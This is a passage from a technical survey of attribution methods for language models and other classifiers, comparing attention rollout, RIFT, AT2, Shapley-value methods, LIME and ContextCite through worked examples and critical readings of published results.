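The original weights were useful, and the adversary's weights were much worse except on the anaemia records. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore showed that trained weights carry information about which words matter, and that searching separately for each text had exaggerated how freely the weights can change. Jain and Wallace showed that different weights can produce the same prediction, and the adversary's results confirmed this. Their less famous finding, that the weights agreed poorly with the effect of removing words, is probably more important for token attribution, and nobody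 in the dispute contested it.

### Combining layers with rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention through all the layers back to the input. Both start by averaging a layer's heads into one matrix W, and then add the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection:

A = ½W + ½I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer L down to the first:

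Rollout = A_L × A_(L−1) × … × A₁

The entry for output position t and input token s is a sum over every route between them, where each route counts as the product of its weights. Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. Its score for s is the largest amount that can flow between s and t:

Flow(s) = max Σⱼ f(t, j), with 0 ≤ f(e) ≤ A(e) for every connection e

Here f is the amount carried by each connection, the sum is over the connections from t to the layer below, and the amount entering each intermediate point must equal the amount leaving it.

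Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether a sentence's next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" token and measured the effect on the prediction. In the top layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a sentiment classifier, all three had correlations with gradients below 0.15. They also warned that rollout and flow would favour early tokens in a decoder unless users corrected for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

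Rollout also gives the same scores whichever class the user wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. In a film review, each word would get the same score as evidence for "positive" as it would for "negative".

### RIFT and the best single route

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, tested how serious the bias in decoders is and proposed an alternative. RIFT uses the same matrices A but treats each connection as a resistor with resistance 1/A. A route's resistance is the sum along it, and a token's score depends only on its best route to the answer position:

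RIFT(s) = 1 / min over routes of Σ 1/A

A connection with a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the sum, so a route with one very weak connection scores badly. A shortest-path algorithm finds the best route for every token in one pass through the layers.

A two-token decoder shows the difference. The first token can attend only to itself. Suppose that in every layer the second token puts 0.6 of its attention on the first and 0.4 on itself, which becomes 0.3 and 0.7 after the residual correction. The scores for the second position's output are:

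| Method | First token, 2 layers | Second token, 2 layers | First token, 10 layers | Second token, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Flow | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| RIFT | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Rollout ends up assigning nearly all the influence to the first token, because the second token takes in more of the first at each layer and the first takes in nothing from the second. In longer texts, early tokens also have far more routes to the answer position than later ones do. With 28 layers, there are 28 routes from the token just before the answer position and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back.

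Jin and colleagues measured a token's actual influence by replacing it with another of the same kind, such as a letter with an unused letter, and recording how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They did this twice for each of 12 tokens per prompt and averaged the sizes of the two changes. They used 576 held-out prompts across four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models. Most of the prompts were artificial lookup tasks, and the rest were questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

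Across nine sets of prompts, RIFT's average rank correlation with these effects ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, while rollout, flow and distance from the answer never exceeded 0.37. The effects of two different replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, so no method could have matched a single replacement perfectly. Flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, and rollout also mostly followed position. Both methods were tested in their standard form, without the correction that Abnar and Zuidema suggested.

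Much of RIFT's success comes from finding the record that contains the answer. On the artificial tasks, a score that only marked the relevant records would have reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, and RIFT's correlation among the remaining tokens was only 0.19 to 0.33. A simpler score, the largest attention weight from the answer position to a token in any layer, was only 0.03 to 0.20 below RIFT. Most of the gain over rollout therefore seems to come from no longer adding up all the routes. The prompts had at most 307 tokens and the answers were single tokens, so long documents and long answers remain untested.

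### Learning which heads to use

RIFT, like rollout, averages the heads of each layer, although heads differ a lot. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give the example of a model that answers a question about a player's shortest field goal and lists all three distances. One head had high weights on exactly those three numbers in the match report, while two others had high weights on apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient per head:

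1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's responses, and choose sentences in the responses to explain.
2. Hide each source token from the model with a probability of one half, and record the log-odds that the model would still write the chosen sentence. Repeat this 32 times per example.
3. For each source token s and head h, compute a_h(s), the head's attention to s averaged over the tokens of the sentence. The token's score is the sum over heads of θ_h × a_h(s), where θ_h is the head's coefficient.
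4. Starting from equal coefficients, adjust them until the summed scores of the visible tokens correlate as closely as possible with the recorded log-odds.
5. For a new response, apply the same coefficients to its attention weights, without any ablations.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models with at most 8 billion parameters. One measure was the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between the measured effects of random ablations and the effects predicted by summing scores. Another was the fall in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient norm, and did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations for each response. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

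The separate linear models needed at least 32 runs of the language model per response for similar accuracy. AT2 takes less than half the time of one run, even when it has to recompute the attention weights. Training it takes about 64,000 runs, so by this count it uses less computation overall after roughly 2,000 responses. Many users can skip the training, since AT2's page on the Python software index PyPI links to ready-made coefficients for several popular models.

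AT2 can't represent interactions between tokens, because it adds up a separate score for each one. Attention weights also reflect the model's whole predicted distribution. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, its heads may attend to evidence for both, and AT2 will credit some of the evidence for "dog" even if the model writes "cat".

### Uses in translation, question answering and written reasoning

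Attention can be checked directly in translation, because people can mark which source word corresponds to each translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues compared a German–English model's attention with such reference alignments. In the best layer, raw weights had an error rate of 29.8% and weights multiplied by vector lengths had 25.0%, compared with 28.4% and 21.0% for two standard alignment programs. The choice of layer also matters, because when the model has just read "a" and is about to write "student", earlier layers attend to "ein" and later ones to "Schüler". A heatmap from an early layer would therefore show the source of "a" instead of the source of "student".

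For questions about a given text, attention can point to the passage behind an answer. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first among the 12 tested words in 55 of 64 prompts for one model and 60 of 64 for the other, while rollout, flow and distance did so in at most 13. A low score is harder to interpret. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, found that methods based on removing text can give little credit to a supporting passage if the model already knows the fact. They tested ContextCite, which fits a linear model to ablations of one response, and three other methods. They did not test AT2, but it probably has the same weakness because it learns from ablations.

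An answer may also come from the model's own written reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied AT2 to a DeepSeek reasoning model, scoring its intermediate sentences as well as the prompt, and again matched the ablation-based method. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses attention in two ways to find reasoning sentences with unusually large influence. The first identifies "receiver" heads, which concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and scores each sentence by the attention it gets from later ones through those heads. The second blocks attention to a sentence and measures how the later tokens change, which tests its influence directly. A third method, which doesn't use attention, generates 100 continuations and compares the final answers with and without the sentence's meaning. All three identified a small number of influential sentences, typically ones where the model plans or backtracks.

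Attribution scores can also improve answers. Each HotpotQA question requires facts from two passages, which are mixed with irrelevant ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored the passages with AT2, kept only the highest-scoring ones and ran the model again. On 4,000 questions, this improved the tested models' answers more than pruning with averaged attention or with 32 ablations per question did. Apart from generating the new answer, this took less extra computation than one run of the model.

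## Removing tokens and dividing credit with Shapley values

Ablation removes parts of the input and runs the model again. Unlike methods that use gradients or attention weights from inside the model, it needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on models available only through a company's API.

### Removing one token at a time

Leave-one-out, like occlusion in images, scores a token by how much the output falls when only that token is removed. For "not bad" this gives (5, 3), the same as gradient times input, because f(a, b) is linear in each word when the other is held fixed. Each word again gets credit for the whole interaction, so the scores sum to 8 instead of 2.

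Repetition causes the opposite error. If a prompt states a fact twice, removing either sentence changes little, so both get scores near zero even if the answer depends on the fact. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with duplicated supporting sentences.

Chatbots raise a further problem, because their answers vary by chance. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replace a token with words that have similar embeddings and sample many answers to each version of the prompt. They then test whether answers to the two versions differ more than answers to the original differ among themselves. In one of their legal examples, the answers were sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. But the replacement often means nearly the same as the original word, so a low score shows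 only that small changes of wording don't matter. Removing the word might still change the answer.

### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. To apply it to a model, let the d features be the players, and let the value function v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

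φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i, the change in output when i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders of adding the features.

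"Not bad" has only two orders:

| Order | Contribution of "not" | Contribution of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 | 3 |
| "bad", then "not" | 5 | −3 |
| Average | 2 | 0 |

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the output with all features present minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every subset get equal scores.
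- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Additivity is the hardest axiom to justify. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that game theorists have called it "mathematically convenient". Without it, other rules for dividing credit would also qualify. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the widely used software SHAP, derive the same formula from a more intuitive requirement called consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every subset, the feature's score must not fall.

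### Why integrated gradients gave the same answer

Integrated gradients also gave (2, 0), for a reason that goes back to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. Suppose "not" is present with probability a and "bad" with probability b, independently. The expected output is then

−1·a(1 − b) − 3·(1 − a)b + 2·ab = −a − 3b + 6ab

which is the smooth function used earlier. Owen called such an expected value the multilinear extension of a game. Its derivative with respect to one word's probability is that word's expected marginal contribution to a random set of the others.

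The path of integrated gradients raises all the probabilities together from 0 to 1. If each word arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, then at time t every other word has already arrived with probability t. Averaging the derivative over t therefore averages a word's contribution over all orders of arrival, which gives its Shapley value.

The agreement depends on which smooth function is used. The function −a − 3b + 6a²b has the same four outputs when each word is fully present or absent, so the Shapley values are still (2, 0), but integrated gradients give (3, −1). Nothing constrains a neural network to follow the multilinear form between a reference embedding and a real one, so the two methods usually disagree on real models.

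### What "absent" means

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so users must decide how to handle the features outside S when computing v(S). Deleting a token shifts the later tokens and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Substituting a reference such as the mask token preserves the positions, but the model may not have been trained on such texts. Averaging over likely replacements keeps the text natural, but the replacements may include the original word. If "not" makes up a fifth of the likely words before "bad", and the others all leave the log-odds at −3, the average is −2, and the leave-one-out score of "not" drops from 5 to 4.

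For tables of data, the main choice is between two kinds of average. The marginal value function fills the absent columns with values from the whole dataset, whatever the present columns contain. The conditional value function uses only values that fit the present columns:

Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The two agree if the columns are independent. Consider a bank's model that outputs 1 for applicants from a certain district and 0 for everyone else. The data also record membership of an ethnic group, which the model ignores. Half the applicants live in the district, half belong to the group, and 90% have either both characteristics or neither. For an applicant with both, the results are:

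| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(district) | 1 | 1 |
| v(group) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of district | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of group | 0 | 0.2 |

Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over whether to credit the group. Someone looking for indirect discrimination may want to credit it, because the district is a proxy for the group. Others find it paradoxical to credit a column that the model never uses. Rozenfeld, who wrote *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) at the lender Capital One, calls the conditional approach unsound from a causal perspective and prefers marginal values. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, warns that marginal values mislead when features are highly dependent.

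These recommendations suit different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Marginal values show what the model responds to, while conditional values show what information each column carries about the model's output. In *SHAP and the Reason for Explanation*, slides on the website of the US insurance regulators' association, Sheh argues that a good explanation may expose a model that uses the "wrong" one of two correlated features. Marginal values are better for that purpose because conditional values spread the credit over both features.

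Each choice also has a technical drawback. Marginal values require running the model on impossible inputs. For instance, if one column is the product of two others, mixing values from different rows breaks that relationship. Kumar and colleagues cite an attack that exploits this by using a model that discriminates on rows from real people but not on the artificial ones, so its SHAP scores look fair.

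Conditional values require estimating how the columns are related for each of the 2^d subsets. They also depend on which columns count as players. Suppose the four outputs for "not bad" are conditional values and someone adds an exact copy of the "bad" column. The score of "not" rises from 2 to 3 and the two copies of "bad" get −0.5 each, although every prediction stays the same.

### Avoiding 2^d runs

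With 20 features there are 1,048,576 subsets. Permutation sampling takes a random order, adds the features one by one and records each change in the output. Repeating this for M orders and averaging takes about M × d runs. Chen and colleagues give a bound on the error. If all outputs lie between 0 and B, then with probability 1 − δ no score is off by more than

B √( 2 ln(2d/δ) / M )

For 10 sentences, 95% confidence and the 50 orders that Chen and colleagues use by default, this worst-case error is 0.49B, or about half the possible range. Reducing it to 0.05B takes about 4,800 orders. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but a ranking based on 50 orders may not separate features with similar scores.

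KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, fits a linear model to the outputs for different subsets, with one coefficient per feature. It gives each subset of k features the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. It also forces the linear model to match the real outputs for the empty and full sets. With all subsets included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For "not bad", the coefficients must sum to 2, and the subsets {"not"} and {"bad"} have equal weight. The fit therefore minimises (−1 − φ_not)² + (−3 − φ_bad)², which gives (2, 0) again.

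In practice, users run KernelSHAP on a sample of subsets. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging over sampled orders on two decision trees, one using 10 features and one using 3 out of 100. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function. But KernelSHAP fills in absent features as if they were independent of the present ones, so it computes something close to marginal values, as Kumar and colleagues note.

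TreeSHAP avoids sampling for models made of decision trees. At a split on a present feature, it follows the branch for that feature's value. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that took each. If 30% went to a leaf with output 0.2 and 70% to a leaf with output 0.9, the average is 0.69. Because Shapley values are additive, it then adds up the scores from all the trees. Kumar and colleagues class this version as conditional, but it gives no credit to a column that appears in no tree, so the group in the bank example would score zero. Another version of TreeSHAP computes marginal values.

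Linear models need no algorithm. With marginal values, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If a credit model adds 2 to the log-odds of default per unit of debt-to-income ratio, and the average ratio is 0.3, an applicant with a ratio of 0.5 gets a score of 0.4 for that feature.

### TokenShapley

Long prompts have thousands of tokens, and running a language model on many subsets of them is expensive. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, avoid this by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, for which exact Shapley values are quick to compute. Their method traces one token of an answer, such as a year or a name, to tokens in a text that the model had in its prompt:

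1. For each token in the text, store the token together with an embedding of the words before it, for example from the start of its sentence.
2. Embed the question followed by the answer up to the token of interest.
3. Find the stored entries whose embeddings are closest to this one.
4. Let subsets of these entries vote on the next token, with closer entries counting for more. A subset has value 1 if the vote favours the token that the model actually wrote, and 0 otherwise.
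5. Compute each entry's Shapley value in this game. To score a sentence or a whole answer, add up the scores of its tokens.

In the experiments, a subset's value depends only on its closest entry, and only the ten closest entries can get a score. Suppose the answer contains the token "1912", and the three closest entries are "1912", "1921" and another "1912", in that order. A subset has value 1 if its closest entry is "1912" and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 5/6, −1/6 and 1/3, which sum to 1. The wrong year scores below zero because adding it to a subset that contains the third entry but not the first lowers the value from 1 to 0.

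This game is easy to solve because an entry can change the vote only if it is among the closest in the subset. The algorithm counts the subsets where that happens without evaluating each one. Its running time is proportional to the number of tokens when one entry votes, and to the square of that number when several do.

The table gives results for Mistral-7B. The first three rows show the percentage of cases where a method found the correct source. The last row shows how much removing the sentences a method selected lowered the log-probability of a news summary. The similarity method compares the language model's internal states for the answer and the text, and ContextCite fits a linear model to the results of ablations.

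| Test | TokenShapley | Similarity of internal states | ContextCite, 64 ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn from several passages (QuoteSum) | 92.2 | 80.7 | not tested |
| Key words in answers (Verifiability-Granular) | 84.8 | 71.3 | not tested |
| Random keys and values | 100 | 73.4 | 100 |
| News summaries | 1.33 | 0.30 | 1.48 |

Xiao and colleagues report that TokenShapley is 11 to 23 percentage points more accurate than the similarity method, but they used their own run of that method as the baseline. Its creators had reported 90.0% and 77.7% on the first two tests, which would reduce the gains in the table to about 2 and 7 points. Exact string matching would also score 100% on the random keys and values. On questions about Wikipedia pages, TokenShapley did about as well as ContextCite at 256 ablations (F1 of 0.417 against 0.412).

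Only the news summaries test what affects the language model's output, and ContextCite did better on them. This is unsurprising, since TokenShapley's scores explain the votes of the nearest-neighbour classifier. A token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the answer, so if the input is "not bad" and the answer is "positive", neither input word can get any credit. TokenShapley is therefore best understood as a way to find supporting text for copied names and numbers, and its exact Shapley values don't make it faithful to the language model.

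### Pruning a prompt

Systems that search for documents before answering often retrieve more text than they need. Chen and colleagues use Shapley values to decide which sentences to keep. They train a small network, with about 3 million parameters, to estimate how useful a set of sentences is for a question. The training data mark which sentences support the answer, and the network learns to give those sentences higher Shapley values than the rest. For a new question, the method estimates each sentence's Shapley value from sampled orderings of the sentences and keeps those with the highest values.

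Earlier, TokenSHAP (2024) applied Shapley values to the tokens of a prompt, using a fixed measure of text similarity as the value function. A learned value function can detect when two sentences answer a question only together. The pruning method ranked supporting sentences above irrelevant ones more reliably than the alternatives on three of the datasets tested, including two that require combining facts, but keyword search was at least as good at finding one planted fact in a long text.

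Averaging over orders takes more computation here too. Leave-one-out is exact after one run per sentence, while sampled Shapley values recalled more supporting sentences than leave-one-out only with about 400 orders or more. With the default of 50 orders, leave-one-out did better on average despite its weakness with duplicates. Using 400 orders is practical with the small network, but running a large language model 400 times for each sentence would not be.

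### Objections and replies

Some objections are to how Shapley values divide credit. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. Every subset of features except the full set then has value 0, so all features get equal scores. With inputs of 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each feature scores 5, even though one input is ten times the other. Equal credit is defensible because the product depends on both factors, but it doesn't show which input was unusual.

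Huang and Marques-Silva argue that Shapley values can be wrong about which features matter. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. They show that a relevant feature can score zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes/no functions in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones.

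Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two features that can each be 0 or 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 if we know only x₁ and 1.25 if we know only x₂. Adding x₁ therefore changes the average by 0.25 if it comes first and by −0.25 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0, while x₂ scores 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues report similar failures in continuous models.

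*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) both trace the problem to the value function. They keep the Shapley formula but propose a value function that is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the example, this gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The new function also discards information, since adding a feature can't undo a guarantee and so no score is ever negative. For "not bad", only the two words together guarantee "positive", so each would score ½, and users would not learn that "bad" by itself is evidence against the label.

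Another reply is that the critics are asking a different question. *MinShap* (2026) distinguishes feature attribution, which measures how much a feature contributes, from feature selection, which determines whether a feature is redundant given the others. Relevance in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense is closer to selection. The zero for x₁ is correct as an average of 0.25 and −0.25, just as the zero for "bad" was an average of 3 and −3. Still, the examples refute the common interpretation that a feature with a SHAP score of zero doesn't matter.

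How often this happens in practice is less clear. An essay for practitioners, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, says that SHAP and other methods usually give a coherent picture of a model, but calls the evidence for this anecdotal. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

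### Use on tables and in decisions about people

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, which uses their value function, on several standard datasets. They scored the two tools' agreement on the top five features from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the first three. Average agreement was 0.37 for predicting income from census data, 0.20 for diagnosing heart conditions from scans, and 0.41 for classifying emails as spam. It was 0.84 for identifying iris flowers from four measurements, so their conclusion that the two tools are essentially uncorrelated is too strong. Where agreement is low, the choice of value function can change which features a doctor or a loan officer sees first, but the scores don't measure which list is more useful to them.

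A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what to change, and Shapley values don't show that. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a score 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0, so a person with x = 1 gets a score of 2 and x has a Shapley value of 2. A reader may take this positive value to mean that a higher x would help, but the score is already at its maximum.

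Studies of SHAP's users are also discouraging. Kumar and colleagues cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. An experiment found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. At a company that researchers observed, managers declared a model useful as soon as they saw that some of its most heavily weighted features matched their business intuition.

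## Fitting a local surrogate to words, sentences or passages

Like the later KernelSHAP, LIME fits a linear model to the original model's outputs on altered versions of an input, but it gives the most weight to the versions that most resemble the unaltered input. The linear model serves as a surrogate for the original model near that input.

### How LIME works

LIME needs only a function that takes an input and returns a number, usually the probability of one class. To explain a prediction about a text, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proceed as follows:

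1. Make several thousand altered copies of the text by deleting random words. LIME first picks how many distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. A deleted word disappears everywhere it occurs.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
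4. Choose K words, such as six or ten, with LASSO. This is a kind of regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes, which makes many of them exactly zero.
5. Fit the linear model again with only those K words, minimising the weighted sum of squared errors. Each word's coefficient is its score.

For images, LIME uses patches of similar pixels as its units and greys them out instead of deleting them. For tables, it draws new rows at random around the original row.

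Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers they had restricted to at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of them. But its explanations can only use the units it starts from. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, no set of patches will show this, since every patch has the same tone.

### Between leave-one-out and Shapley values

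For "not bad" there are only four possible copies, so we can use all of them. Let the full text have a weight of 1, each single word ½, and the empty text ¼. The best-fitting linear model for the log-odds is then

g(a, b) = −8/3 + 3a + b

and the scores are 3 for "not" and 1 for "bad". The Shapley values were (2, 0) and the leave-one-out scores (5, 3), so LIME's scores are in between.

These weights halve for every missing word, which is equivalent to including each word independently with probability 2/3. Adding "not" changes the output by 5 if "bad" is present and by −1 if it is absent, so its score is 5 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 3. The same calculation for "bad" gives 3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = 1. Leave-one-out uses only the case where the other word is present, while the Shapley value weights both cases equally. The table shows what happens if the weight falls faster or more slowly.

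| Factor for each missing word | Chance that the other word is present | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/10 | 10/11 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | 5 | 3 |

Equal weights match the Shapley value only when there are two features. With more features, they weight every subset the same, whereas the Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight. LIME's scores also need not add up to any particular total. The fitted surrogate predicts 4/3 for the full review instead of the true value, 2, because LIME lacks KernelSHAP's requirement that the surrogate match the model on the full and empty texts.

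LIME's default weights for text behave differently from the ones in this example. According to Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the default weight of a copy with a share t of its words deleted is

exp( −(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 × 0.25²) )

This gives a weight of about 0.50 to a copy with half its words missing, but only 0.0003 to the empty text. With these weights, the scores for "not bad" become almost exactly (5, 3). In a 20-word review, a copy has a weight of 0.995 with one word missing, 0.50 with ten missing and 0.02 with 18 missing. The "local" in LIME's name therefore includes texts missing half their words.

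### The wolf and husky study

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier to test whether explanations would reveal the flaw. They chose 20 training photos so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

They then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mislabeled a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same photos. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

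The study shows that LIME can reveal an obvious flaw. It had no control group that looked at the photos twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from participants having more time to think. It also didn't test a sound classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have lowered trust in a good model too.

The experiment on newsgroup posts is less artificial. A classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on web pages from outside the newsgroups, which confirmed the problem without relying on the explanations. People recruited online, who weren't experts in machine learning, improved the accuracy on those pages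 by marking words for removal. They spent just under 11 minutes in total over three rounds.

### Instability across samples and kernel widths

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one patient in a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples per run, and recorded the top five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently. For image classifiers, *GLIME* (2023) measured the overlap between repeated explanations as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. At the default width, the overlap was about 0.4 even with over 2,000 samples, so two lists of ten features would share about six.

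More samples help, but it's hard to know how many are enough. On long film reviews, *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that below about 4,000 samples, a slight change in the number gave a very different explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores converge as the number of samples grows, but the sample size their guarantee requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes the factor exp(10/ν²), where ν is the width. At the default width of 0.25, this factor is about 10⁶⁹, so the guarantee can't be used to choose a sample size.

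The kernel width affects the scores even with unlimited samples. In an example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" in a review scored below zero at a width of about 0.1 and above zero at widths over 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

Choosing a width is difficult partly because the right width depends on the question. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built artificial data in which a decision tree splits the cases into groups, and different features matter in each group. LIME with its default sampling range mostly found the features that define the groups. When they reduced the range to a tenth for one case, LIME found the features that mattered within that case's group. Someone who wants to know why one loan application failed, compared with very similar ones, needs a narrow range. But a narrow kernel can make the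 fit less stable because, as *GLIME* explains, most samples then have weights near zero, which leaves little information to determine the coefficients.

S-LIME increases the number of samples until the selection of features is stable. GLIME changes how LIME draws the samples, which gave stable explanations of images from 200 to 400 samples. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) replaces the linear model with a curved one. The curved model matched the predictions of tabular classifiers more accurately, but it has no single coefficient to use as a feature's score. None of these changes has settled the choice of width. *Green LIME* (2025) says it is still under discussion, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists both the width and the random sampling among LIME's limitations. It makes sense to repeat the explanation with different random samples and a few widths, and to trust only the features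 that keep their sign and rough rank.

### ContextCite

A language model's answer often depends on documents in its prompt, such as news articles that it has just retrieved. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, adapted the surrogate approach to find which parts of those documents led to a given statement. The units, which they call sources, are usually sentences. The method has four steps:

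1. Split the documents into d sources, and leave the question and the model's response unchanged.
2. Choose n random ablations, keeping each source with a probability of one half. Write each ablation as a list v of ones (kept) and zeros (removed).
3. For each ablation, compute the probability f(v) that the model would write the original response, and convert it to log-odds.
4. Fit a linear model to the log-odds with LASSO. Its coefficients w₁ to w_d are the scores.

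The fit minimises

Σᵢ ( ln[ f(vᵢ) / (1 − f(vᵢ)) ] − b − w·vᵢ )² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where b is a constant and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The same approach had already worked for training data in datamodels.

For each ablation, ContextCite computes the probability of the original response instead of generating a new one. This takes a single pass through the model. ContextCite then fits a linear model to the log-odds because, unlike probabilities, they have no upper or lower limit.

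Unlike LIME, ContextCite weights all ablations equally, however far they are from the full text. With all four subsets of "not bad" and no penalty, it would give (2, 0). A typical ablation removes about half the sources, so the surrogate describes the model's behaviour over a wide range of shortened prompts rather than near the original prompt.

ContextCite's worked example is an answer by Llama-3-8B about the weather in Antarctica, based on a text of 98 sentences. The method used 32 ablations, about a third of the runs that leave-one-out would need. Ordinary regression couldn't determine 98 coefficients and a constant from 32 measurements, because infinitely many solutions would fit perfectly. LASSO can work because most of the true effects are close to zero. Here, only two sentences mattered much. The measured log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present,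 and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. A linear model describes this case well, but it would be a poor fit if the answer needed both sentences at once.

ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient norms and semantic similarity on news article summaries and two sets of questions. As with AT2, the tests measured the LDS and how much the response's probability fell when the top-scoring sources were removed. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on the other model, Phi-3-mini.

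### Verifying statements, pruning prompts and finding planted text

If the sentences that led to a statement don't support it, the statement may be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 questions from each of the datasets HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They gave Llama-3-8B the top sources for its own answer and asked it whether the answer was correct. It distinguished right from wrong answers substantially better than when it saw the full text. Some of this gain may come from having less text to read, since language models often overlook facts in long prompts.

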